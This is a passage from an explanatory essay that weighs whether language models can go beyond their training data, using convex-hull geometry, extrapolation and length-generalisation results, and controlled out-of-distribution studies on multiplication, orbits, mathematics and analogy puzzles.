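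The argument can be saved only with an embedding coarse enough to keep a model's new texts inside the hull and fine enough to keep every idea beyond human thought outside it. The results on high dimensions make such an embedding hard to find. An embedding with enough dimensions to tell ideas apart will probably put tomorrow's newspaper outside the hull of everything written before, though the experiments so far concern images, and text could differ in detail. Leaving the hull therefore doesn't show that a model is original, since even the most routine human writing leaves it.

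These theorems describe new points drawn from the same source as the data. They show that if a model's output resembled new human writing, it would almost always fall outside the hull in a high-dimensional space. They can't show that a given program produces such output. A program that only averaged its inputs would stay inside the hull in any number of dimensions, and a transformer does compute weighted averages at many steps.

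## Does the way a transformer computes keep its output inside a hull?

An attention head, one part of a transformer, outputs a weighted average of vectors, so its output always lies in the convex hull of those vectors. This is the best support for premise 2 in how a transformer computes. But the head computes the vectors from the current prompt, so their hull is not the hull of the human corpus. Later steps then move the result outside even the prompt vectors' hull.

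### One layer, step by step

A transformer passes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives the token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each a list of $d$ numbers. At a given position, the head compares the query with the keys of all the tokens it can read, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights:

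$$o=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the attention scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output $o$ is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors, and Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, point out that it can't leave the convex hull of those vectors. A lemma in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) shows that, under a mild condition, the head can reach every point of that hull.

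The corpus shaped the learned tables during training, but the head does not average corpus texts when someone uses the model. If a user pastes in laboratory measurements taken that morning, the corners of the hull depend on numbers that nobody had written down before.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head uses these vectors as its values. With equal weights, its output at the second token is (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the segment that forms their hull. The layer multiplies this by another learned table, the output projection. If the projection doubles every number, the result is (1, 1), which is off the segment. The layer then adds the second token's vector from before the attention step, (0, 1), and gets (1, 2). This addition is called the residual connection.

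A defender of premise 2 could correctly object that these steps have only moved the hull, because scaling and shifting turn an average of points into the same average of the moved points. Doubling the two values and adding (0, 1) sends them to (2, 1) and (0, 3), and (1, 2) is still halfway between them. The feed-forward step doesn't preserve averages in this way, because it contains a nonlinear function. A simple example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. If the step computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the first coordinate $x$ and adds the result to that coordinate, it moves (2, 1) to (3, 1) but leaves (0, 3) and (1, 2) where they were. The segment from (3, 1) to (0, 3) no longer passes through (1, 2).

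The nonlinear step also lets the network compute things that no average can. Richter and Wattenhofer prove that a single weighted average can't represent "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. In the simplest case, the head has one value for the bit 0 and another for the bit 1. Given two equal bits, it returns one of those two values, and given different bits, it returns a point between them. Any straight cut that puts both values on the "no" side puts everything between them there too. Two ReLUs are enough to solve the problem for bits $a$ and $b$:

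$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

This gives 0 for two zeros, 1 for different bits and 0 for two ones.

Richter and Wattenhofer suspected that the hull still makes networks harder to train. They trained more than 25,000 small models, some with softmax and some with a replacement that allows negative weights. On one task, finding a particular token in a sequence, every design succeeded under some training settings, but the softmax designs succeeded under fewer. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) describes another modified head that leaves the hull, along with a way to compute how far outside it gets.

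The model's last step is to choose a token. A point midway between "shake" and "synthesis" isn't a word, so after "protein" the model writes one or the other. *Settling* (2026) lists this discrete choice and the nonlinear layers among the reasons the result about heads "should not be generalized to complete Transformer architectures without qualification".

### Tokens that can never come first

A hull does limit what a model can write at one step, the choice of the next token. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score of $w_i\cdot h$, sometimes plus a constant, where $h$ is the model's final vector and $w_i$ is the token's output embedding. The token with the highest score gets the highest probability. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that if a token's output embedding lies inside the hull of the others, some other token always outscores it.

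If three tokens have embeddings at the positions of the three nails, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a fourth has its embedding at (1, 1), then the fourth embedding is a weighted average of the other three. For any $h$, the fourth token's score is therefore the same weighted average of the other three scores. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no choice of $h$ gives the fourth token a higher score than all three others. For example, the four scores are 0, 4, 4 and 2 when $h=(1,1)$, and 0, −4, −4 and −2 when $h=(-1,-1)$.

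Demeter and colleagues found the effect in small pre-transformer language models. They used an approximate method to find words inside the hull, and recorded the highest probability each word received on the training text. In one model with 50-dimensional embeddings, the top 500 words inside the hull averaged 0.004%, against 44.3% for the top 500 outside it. In another model with 200-dimensional embeddings, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%, so the relative disadvantage of words inside the hull was much smaller.

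Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test that also allows for the added constants. They found tokens that could never come first in 13 of 143 translation models, but in none of the seven language models they checked, which included GPT-2. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or artifacts of text processing, and only two were word stems, one of them "erecti". *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same test on two more transformer language models and finding no such token. These results fit the geometry of high dimensions, where a point seldom falls inside the hull of others. Grivas and colleagues estimate that 10,000 random output embeddings would have no unreachable token if they had more than about 30 dimensions.

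Even an unreachable token does little harm. A model that samples at random can still produce it, and a model that always takes the top token can often spell the same word from smaller tokens. The restriction applies to individual vocabulary entries, and a new idea rarely depends on any single entry.

An attention head can have the same problem with its keys, since no query gives the top score to a key inside the hull of the others. According to *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023), layer normalisation removes this problem by rescaling vectors to a standard size. Keys of equal length lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is inside the hull of the others.

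### What networks do far from their data

An answer outside the hull can still be wrong. Howard objected that a fitted curve goes wrong outside the area its data cover. Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied this in feed-forward ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). They trained the networks on known functions, then checked the predictions at points further and further from the origin, beyond the training data. The predictions became straight lines almost at once, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation. For an idealised two-layer network of infinite width, they proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$.

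Take a falling stone and ignore air resistance. If it falls one unit of distance in the first second, it has fallen 0, 1, 4 and 9 units after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. A small ReLU network fits these four measurements exactly:

$$f(t)=t+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)$$

Between measurements, the formula stays close to the true distance. At $t=2.5$ it gives 6.5, and the true value is 6.25. Beyond $t=2$ the formula is $5t-6$, so at ten seconds it gives 44, while the stone has fallen 100.

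Now suppose the four numbers are the prices of a courier who charges 1 for the first kilometre, 3 for the second and 5 for every kilometre after that. The data and the network are the same, but 44 is now the correct price for ten kilometres, and the formula stays correct at any distance. A linear continuation is right when the process behind the data continues linearly, and we can't tell from the four measurements whether it does.

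Xu and colleagues found that pattern in experiments where ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The networks did extrapolate linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. Without that coverage, even a linear function is ambiguous, since $x$ and $|x|$ agree on all positive numbers. Replacing the ReLU with a function that suited the target also helped, much as fitting a sine rather than a parabola worked for the sine wave. A two-layer network with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

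The failures on curved functions support Howard's claim, but his picture of curves shooting off in wild directions fits these networks less well, because they continue the last trend. It fits transformers even less. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of a trained, infinitely wide network within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the data. In tests on small networks, plain ReLU versions continued the trend at the edge of the data, while versions with layer normalisation levelled off. Transformers normally have such a normalisation step in every layer. Levelling off is safer than growing without limit but no more accurate, and it would give the wrong answer for both the stone and the courier.

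Xu and colleagues also looked at networks that apply one small module repeatedly across a graph, such as a road map. To find a shortest route, a program repeatedly adds the length of a road to the distance so far and keeps the smallest total. If the network is designed to take the minimum, the module only has to learn addition, which is linear. Networks built this way did well on graphs of sizes they had never trained on. The whole task isn't linear, but these networks only had to extrapolate the linear step.

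### Long multiplication

Long multiplication shows how far a repeated step can go. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as $a_i$ and $b_j$. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives the school method as a rule for each digit $c_k$ of the answer and each carry $r_k$, starting from a carry of zero:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\Big\lfloor\frac{s_k+r_{k-1}}{10}\Big\rfloor$$

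Multiplying 47 by 36 can be done one column at a time. The units column is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. The tens column is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45, and the carry makes it 49, which gives 9 and a carry of 4. The hundreds column is 4 × 3 = 12, and the carry makes it 16, which gives 6 and a carry of 1, so the answer is 1,692. Someone who can do these steps can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. If the number of digits is one of the coordinates, a problem with 1,000-digit factors lies far outside the hull of a training set that stops at ten digits, even though every step in solving it is familiar.

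A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. If it outputs the product of two numbers straight away, it has to compute the sums and carries behind each digit within those layers. If it writes out intermediate results first, a practice known as chain of thought, those results become part of the input for later tokens, and each token it writes gets another pass through the layers.

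Models that don't write out intermediate steps do badly even when the test problems are the same length as the training problems. In the study that gives the formulas, models with two to twelve layers got fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right after standard training, according to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. When the researchers added one extra training signal, the two-layer model reached 99%, as University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* reports. The network could therefore represent the calculation, but standard training had failed to find it.

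The best language models now do much better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, up to nine digits by nine. In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That pair is an obvious choice, so its product may well be in the training data. Choosing at random from the about $8\times10^{17}$ ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers would make a stronger test.

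### How far a learned rule carries

Transformers have had mixed results with length generalisation, which means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training. Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained to add 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones, but that training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite this as evidence that failures may not be due to too small a model or too few examples.

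Yang and colleagues asked how long the training examples must be to guarantee success at every length. They assumed an ideal learner that sees every possible example up to some length and fits them all perfectly. Even so, for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the rule. Two rules can agree on every input up to an enormous length and then differ. If the network computes with fixed precision, as real hardware does, a length that grows exponentially with the size of the rule is sufficient, and some rules need examples that long. These are worst cases, and many simple rules need much shorter examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) reports that the length of the longest training example determines how far a transformer extrapolates, while the number of examples determines how reliably it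 does so.

The type of task also affects how far a transformer can go beyond its training length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that tracks a changing state and writes down each intermediate state. One kind of task resembles turning a dial with six positions, where exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. After training on short sequences of turns, the model could handle much longer ones. The other kind resembles following a ball under five shuffled cups. Many shuffles move the ball from the second cup to the fourth, which makes it harder for the attention head to concentrate on the relevant step. On this kind of task, the model could handle only sequences up to a fixed multiple of its training length.

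Huang and colleagues proved that the model can get past this limit by training on its own output. Once it can solve problems of a given length, it writes out solutions, trains on them and can then solve problems twice as long. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a similar method for multiplication. A commenter on *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* thinks people mostly work this way too, moving beyond what they know in small steps.

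The network that has extrapolated furthest in multiplication so far is tiny and isn't a transformer. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, wrote the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for a single step from problems with factors two to six bits long. When applied repeatedly, it solved every test problem correctly, up to factors of 4,096 bits, whose products have about 2,467 decimal digits. It rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which stops small errors from building up. Without a correction of this kind, a process that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

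Wei gave small transformers the same grid and the same training. They learned the single step perfectly but scored 0% on larger problems when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes the failure to softmax, because the way it spreads weight over the cells depends on the size of the grid. Here the averaging in attention causes a failure far from the data by blurring a step the network had learned, not by confining the answer to a hull of training examples.

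Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, trained language models to multiply using an external memory that they could read one symbol at a time. In the training problems, the first factor had up to ten digits and the second had one or two. Mamba, a type of model that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of using attention over the whole text, then got 100% right when the first factor had 1,000 digits. Pythia, a transformer, got 79% right with a 20-digit first factor and a one-digit second factor, and 12% with a 14-digit first factor and a two-digit second factor. It got almost nothing right beyond those lengths.

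In both studies, people designed the training around an algorithm they already knew, so the networks extended a human rule without discovering one. But Malach and colleagues also proved that, for any task a computer can solve, there are training examples from which a model with fixed memory and such a tool can learn to solve it at any length, with an error rate as small as one likes. This bears directly on the complaint that models only recombine, because the learner in their proof does little more than match strings against its training examples. A program that only looks up familiar steps can therefore carry out an arbitrarily long computation if it has somewhere to write down the results.

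Writing out more steps doesn't always help. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan trained existing language models to judge whether statements in logic are true, then tested them on statements with longer proofs than any in training. On varied problems with fairly short proofs, models that wrote out a proof first usually beat models that answered at once. On a narrow family of problems with very long proofs, the models that wrote out a proof did worse than the others by as much as 50 percentage points, partly because many of their attempts never reached an answer. One remedy is to reason in segments and carry forward only a summary. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each segment stayed about as long as those in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders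 of magnitude.

A model with access to a computer can avoid most of these difficulties by writing a program. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models, notes that commercial language models often use tools for larger calculations, though they still make mistakes. The program may be a single line of Python that occurs thousands of times in the corpus, but given two new 1,000-digit numbers, it returns a product that almost certainly appears in no human text. The computer does the arithmetic, so a correct product isn't evidence that the model itself can multiply well. But the model can read the product in its prompt and continue from there.

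## How do models do when tests depart from their training data in a controlled way?

Howard decides that a model has left its training data only after it has failed. If "inside the training distribution" covers every recombination of what the corpus contains, very few requests fall outside it. Saying that a model failed because it left the distribution explains the failure only if the critic could have predicted it. A fair test of the weaker argument, that reliability falls with distance from the training data, therefore needs a measure of distance that researchers fix in advance.

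Some researchers train small models from scratch, so they know every example the model has seen and can measure exactly how far a test is from the training data. These models are far smaller than the ones people use. Other researchers take a finished commercial model and alter a familiar task, for example by reordering the alphabet, until it resembles nothing the model is likely to have read. They can only estimate the distance from the training data, because developers rarely publish it. With either method, the altered task should be no harder than the original, or a model may fail because of the added difficulty, as a person would, and not because the task is unfamiliar.

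### Small models on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models only on problems about transforming strings of capital letters. One operation, ROT13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other, a shift, moves the first letter to the end and turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem names two operations to apply in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

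The model got 100% right on pairs of operations from its training. When the researchers trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, two shifts in a row, it got 0.01% right. Its intermediate strings were correct, but it then finished the problem as it would have finished a similar pair from training. The few correct answers were accidents, because for some strings the wrong operation produces the right result. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

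When the researchers trained the model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the other, every answer was right but every intermediate string was wrong. Both orders give the same result. For example, ABCD becomes OPQN by way of either NOPQ or BCDA. The model kept writing the intermediate string from the order it was trained on. With a third operation, for which order does matter, it got nothing right, whichever order it was trained on.

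Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Scores also fell to 0% when the test used letters missing from the training data or familiar letters in new arrangements. Inserting a meaningless token into a problem lowered scores too, and lowered them more when the token was among the letters and operation names than when it was in the surrounding instructions.

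These results are good evidence for the weaker argument, because the researchers set the distance in advance and the new problems were mostly no harder than the old ones. But the training data fitted two rules. In the three-pair experiment, every training problem that began with a shift ended with ROT13, so a model that ignored the name of the second operation after a shift would have made no mistakes in training. A corpus with many operations in many combinations would rule out that shortcut. The model also quickly learned the missing pair once that pair made up only about 0.015% of some further training data.

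Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also found them in two general language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they trained further on the same strings. The results for these two models show how they generalise from a narrow set of new problems, but are less informative about what they learned from the human corpus.

The study also offers a theorem. Let $R_{\text{train}}$ be the average loss on the training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ the expected loss on the test distribution, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The distance TV, for total variation, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Apart from a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows,

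$$R_{\text{test}}\le R_{\text{train}}+2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}.$$

This ceiling on the loss guarantees good performance at a small distance, but it doesn't show that performance is bad at a large one. At TV = 1 the ceiling is at least $2B$, and since no loss can exceed $B$, the theorem rules out no possible loss. This is true of the test on the missing pair, because none of its problems occurred in training. A second theorem concludes that the chance of success falls exponentially with novelty, but it assumes that each novel element multiplies that chance by a factor below one. The experiments, not the theorems, support the claim that reliability falls.

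### An orbit model without gravity

A test can also keep the subject the same and change the question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems outside its training data, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is exact).

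Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them, and the same force explains why apples fall. To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

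The transformer was excellent at its training task, but it could do that task without calculating forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. The models nearly always picked legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, so it had retained the information needed to predict the next move.

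The force test was also harder than it looks, because the force depends on the planet's mass and an orbit contains very little information about that mass. Light and heavy planets on the same orbit accelerate almost equally. The planet's mass does make the sun wobble slightly, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 of the distance between the earth and the sun, which is less than the steps of about 0.014 in which the transformer received positions. The comparison model received the masses directly. The difficulty of inferring mass could explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not errors in its direction, since the force points at the sun whatever the planet's mass.

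*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the outcome depends on a few general features of the training. A transformer that can look back over a long stretch of an orbit fits the parameters of an ellipse, as Kepler did. When it can attend only to the most recent positions, it comes to represent forces. The arithmetic of motion shows why. For short, equal time steps $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is

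$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The last two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. To predict the next one, the model also needs the acceleration $a_t$, which comes from the force. With a longer history, it can fit a curve instead. Liu (2026) concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that transformers should have at least some attention heads that work over short stretches of time, because forces act over short stretches too. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, such built-in preferences need to contain little information about the law, but the model can't learn the law without them. People who already knew Newton's answer chose these preferences, so the result shows that the architecture can represent the law but doesn't show that the model would have found the right restriction unaided.

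The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the transformer in these experiments is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. It also reports that Vafa and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the orbital data in the prompt. These models predicted the trajectories well but still produced strange force laws. Distance from the training data is a poor explanation for this failure, because Newton's law appears many times in the human corpus. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes the researchers as asking whether models have so far moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they ever could.

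### Mathematics problems sorted by kind of creativity

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into matched sets of training and test problems. For exploratory creativity, the test problems are larger versions of the training problems. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles inside an eight-sided figure and is tested on a twelve-sided one. For combinational creativity, the model trains on two skills separately and is tested on problems that need both. It might train on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, and then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

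For transformational creativity, the test problem looks like the practice problems, but the practised method becomes impractical. One practice problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. Working through the cases by the number of c's gives 130. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ that can be formed from three different letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. The list of cases grows with $n$, but there is a shortcut. An unlimited supply of letters would allow $3^n$ words, and only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout need more than $n-1$ copies, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

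The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each experiment and rewarded correct answers. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised levels of difficulty and by 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training raised accuracy on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on problems that combined two practised skills mostly rose by only a few points. On the transformational problems, the model's accuracy stayed close to zero in most settings.

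The gains shrink as the test moves away from the practice, as the weaker argument predicts. The transformational result is harder to interpret, because the practice rewarded only the old method. In one setting, about the rank of a matrix, the model's earlier training had already equipped it to solve 70% of the unconventional problems, and the narrow practice reduced that to about 40%.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models released between January and April 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero as the problems became more complex. Allowing more attempts helped at moderate complexity, but on one type of counting problem the models failed every attempt at the highest level, even though an efficient method needs to track only 36 intermediate states.

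However, models can do worse on more complex problems even when those problems are no further from their training data. A longer calculation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even when every step is familiar. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests another cause. In its failed attempts at matrix problems, calculation fell from about 65% of the text at the lowest level of complexity to below 40% at level 7. Guesses about the answer took up more of the text, although the calculations it still did were more accurate at the higher levels. It failed partly because it stopped calculating, which a model can do even on problems it has all the knowledge to solve.

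### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the models depended on the familiar alphabet, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) they made new alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or by using symbols instead. They included the new alphabet in each prompt. For example, in an alphabet where u and b have swapped places, a u c d should change to a u c e.

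On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, which shows that the new versions were not harder in themselves. The models' scores dropped in the new alphabets, most of all with symbols. When Lewis and Mitchell asked only for the next letter in a new alphabet, the models usually gave the right one, so they could follow the instructions. On the most complicated puzzles, people and models both did badly in every alphabet.

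In a second kind of puzzle, the solver fills a gap in a grid of numbers. GPT-4 solved 81% when the gap was in its usual place, at the bottom right, and 48% when it was elsewhere, while people solved 72% and 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, which still solved 79%. Both changes make the grid look unfamiliar, but only moving the gap lowered GPT-4's accuracy much. The weaker argument therefore depends on a measure of distance that shows which departures matter, and nobody has a general measure of this kind.

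*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) answers that the models could reason by analogy but had trouble with the counting that the puzzles required. In a scrambled alphabet, the solver has to count positions to find which letter follows which. GPT-4 reached a roughly human level on a related set of puzzles when it could write and run code to do the counting, and did much worse when it couldn't.

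*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five much newer models on the letter puzzles. Each model got 1,200 puzzles in one scrambled alphabet. Half used neighbouring letters, and half used letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
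| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the puzzles with letters two places apart. Four of the five models did better than that, and GLM-5.3 did much worse. The difficulty has nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4, but some other recent models still have it, mostly on certain tasks. When asked to fix one wrong letter in a sequence with letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 got 48% right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%.

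The improvement has several possible causes. Lewis and Mitchell tested models that answered without reasoning first, whereas GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, and its score on neighbouring letters rose from 89% at low effort to 99% at high effort. Long and colleagues took their puzzles from the earlier debate, so similar examples may also have entered the training data since then. They used only one scrambled alphabet, and a new one for each puzzle would be a stronger test. Still, GPT-4's failures on this task did not reflect a permanent limit of language models.

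François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that every task would be new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge used the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as an example of easy problems that leading models couldn't solve. Newer models have since done far better on it. Both high and low scores need careful interpretation, because developers can train on similar puzzles and results depend on the software around the model, which may let it write programs and check them against the examples. A high score shows that the model and its software together can handle new rules of this type, but not how far those rules were from the model's training data.

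### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua are unusual in tying an experiment directly to the convex hull. They place a task beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon" if it meets any of three conditions: it requires extrapolation outside the hull of the training data, it needs causal reasoning that the model's learned statistics don't contain, or it depends on information from after the training cutoff. They say their test case, a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage, meets all three.

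Kimuya and colleagues compared measurements from the real circuit with two sets of invented data. For one set, they gave a language model only the nominal voltages and currents. For the other, they also gave it the full experimental procedure, including the circuit diagram, the types of diode and current sensor, and the rule for averaging 10,000 samples. In both cases the model wrote a script that generated the numbers.

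The invented data were easy to tell from the real data. In a real experiment, voltage and current have separate measurement errors, so they never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical mismatch was $5.78\times10^{-3}$ ohms in the measurements and $5.31\times10^{-17}$ ohms in the invented data. Computers normally keep about 16 significant digits, so a mismatch near $10^{-17}$ is the rounding error left when a script calculates resistance from voltage and current. The data from the guided script also had a kurtosis of 65.4, compared with 3 for a bell curve, because a few extreme values dominated. All of its voltages were below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to have any limiting effect.

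The link to the hull is much weaker. Kimuya and colleagues place the circuit outside it because the training texts rarely combine the relevant semiconductor physics with measurements of a short circuit over time. But rarity doesn't settle whether a point is inside a hull. They would have to choose an embedding and compute the answer there, and their argument includes neither step. They also place the ordinary form of Ohm's law securely inside the hull, because textbooks are full of it. But in an embedding with many dimensions, a new homework question about the ordinary law would almost certainly fall outside as well, so the hull doesn't separate the task the model should manage from the one it should fail.

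Inventing measurements is also a doubtful test of discovery. A sensor's exact errors on a given day don't follow from any theory, and a physicist who wrote down readings without running the circuit would be committing fraud, however realistic the numbers looked. The third condition has a similar problem. Last night's football score is unavailable to every model trained before the match, but also to anyone who hasn't heard the result.

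Arguably, the experiment tested simulation and the model did it badly. A competent engineer given the full procedure would have written a script that reached the voltages where the diodes act and added separate noise to voltage and current, neither of which needs new physics. The standard of comparison is also limited, because the researchers judge the data against a modified Ohm's law that, by their own account, diverges over long durations. One poor simulation of one circuit can't support their conclusion that the limit is "inherent to the autoregressive architecture", which would cover every model that generates one token at a time.

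A test is closer to discovery when the model is given observations and has to find the law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) sets this task in an invented world where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. An object there moves at full speed as soon as something pushes it and stops the instant the push ends. The model reads 12 descriptions of what a careful witness would see and must explain them with as few rules as possible. It may not use words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction", or the name of any physicist, which makes it harder to recite a textbook. A judge checks the rules against six criteria and fails any set in which an object builds up speed or coasts.

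This design fixes the departure from ordinary physics in advance and has a definite right answer. But it is closer to existing human text than it seems, because Aristotle also taught that an object moves only while something pushes it, and people have written about his physics for more than two thousand years.

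## How can a model trained on human text outperform the humans who wrote it?

An average can be more accurate than any of the figures that went into it. This counts against premise 3 of the strong argument, which places every idea beyond human thought outside the convex hull of human texts. Suppose a trail climbs steadily and two hikers each write down one height. Ana records 100 metres at kilometre 10, and Ben records 300 metres at kilometre 30. Neither has been to kilometre 20. If each guesses its height from the one height they know, Ana guesses 100 metres and Ben guesses 300. A program that draws a straight line between the two records gives 200 metres, which is correct. The point (20, 200) is the average of (10, 100) and (30, 300), so it lies inside the hull of what the hikers wrote, even though neither of them knew the height there.

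Anyone who read both notes could work this out, so the answer is better than either author's but does not exceed the human cognitive envelope, the best performance any human can reach. This changes when there are too many notes for a person to read. If a billion hikers measure the same summit with independent errors, the average of their figures is extremely precise, and by definition it lies in the hull of those figures. A person reading one figure a second would need almost 32 years to read them all. People with computers could average them quickly, so whether the average exceeds the envelope depends on which tools the comparison allows. Premise 3 is false at least for unaided people.

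A language model, however, is trained to match what people write, including their mistakes, rather than to be right about summits. This gives sceptics a better argument for a ceiling on its performance.

### The case for a ceiling

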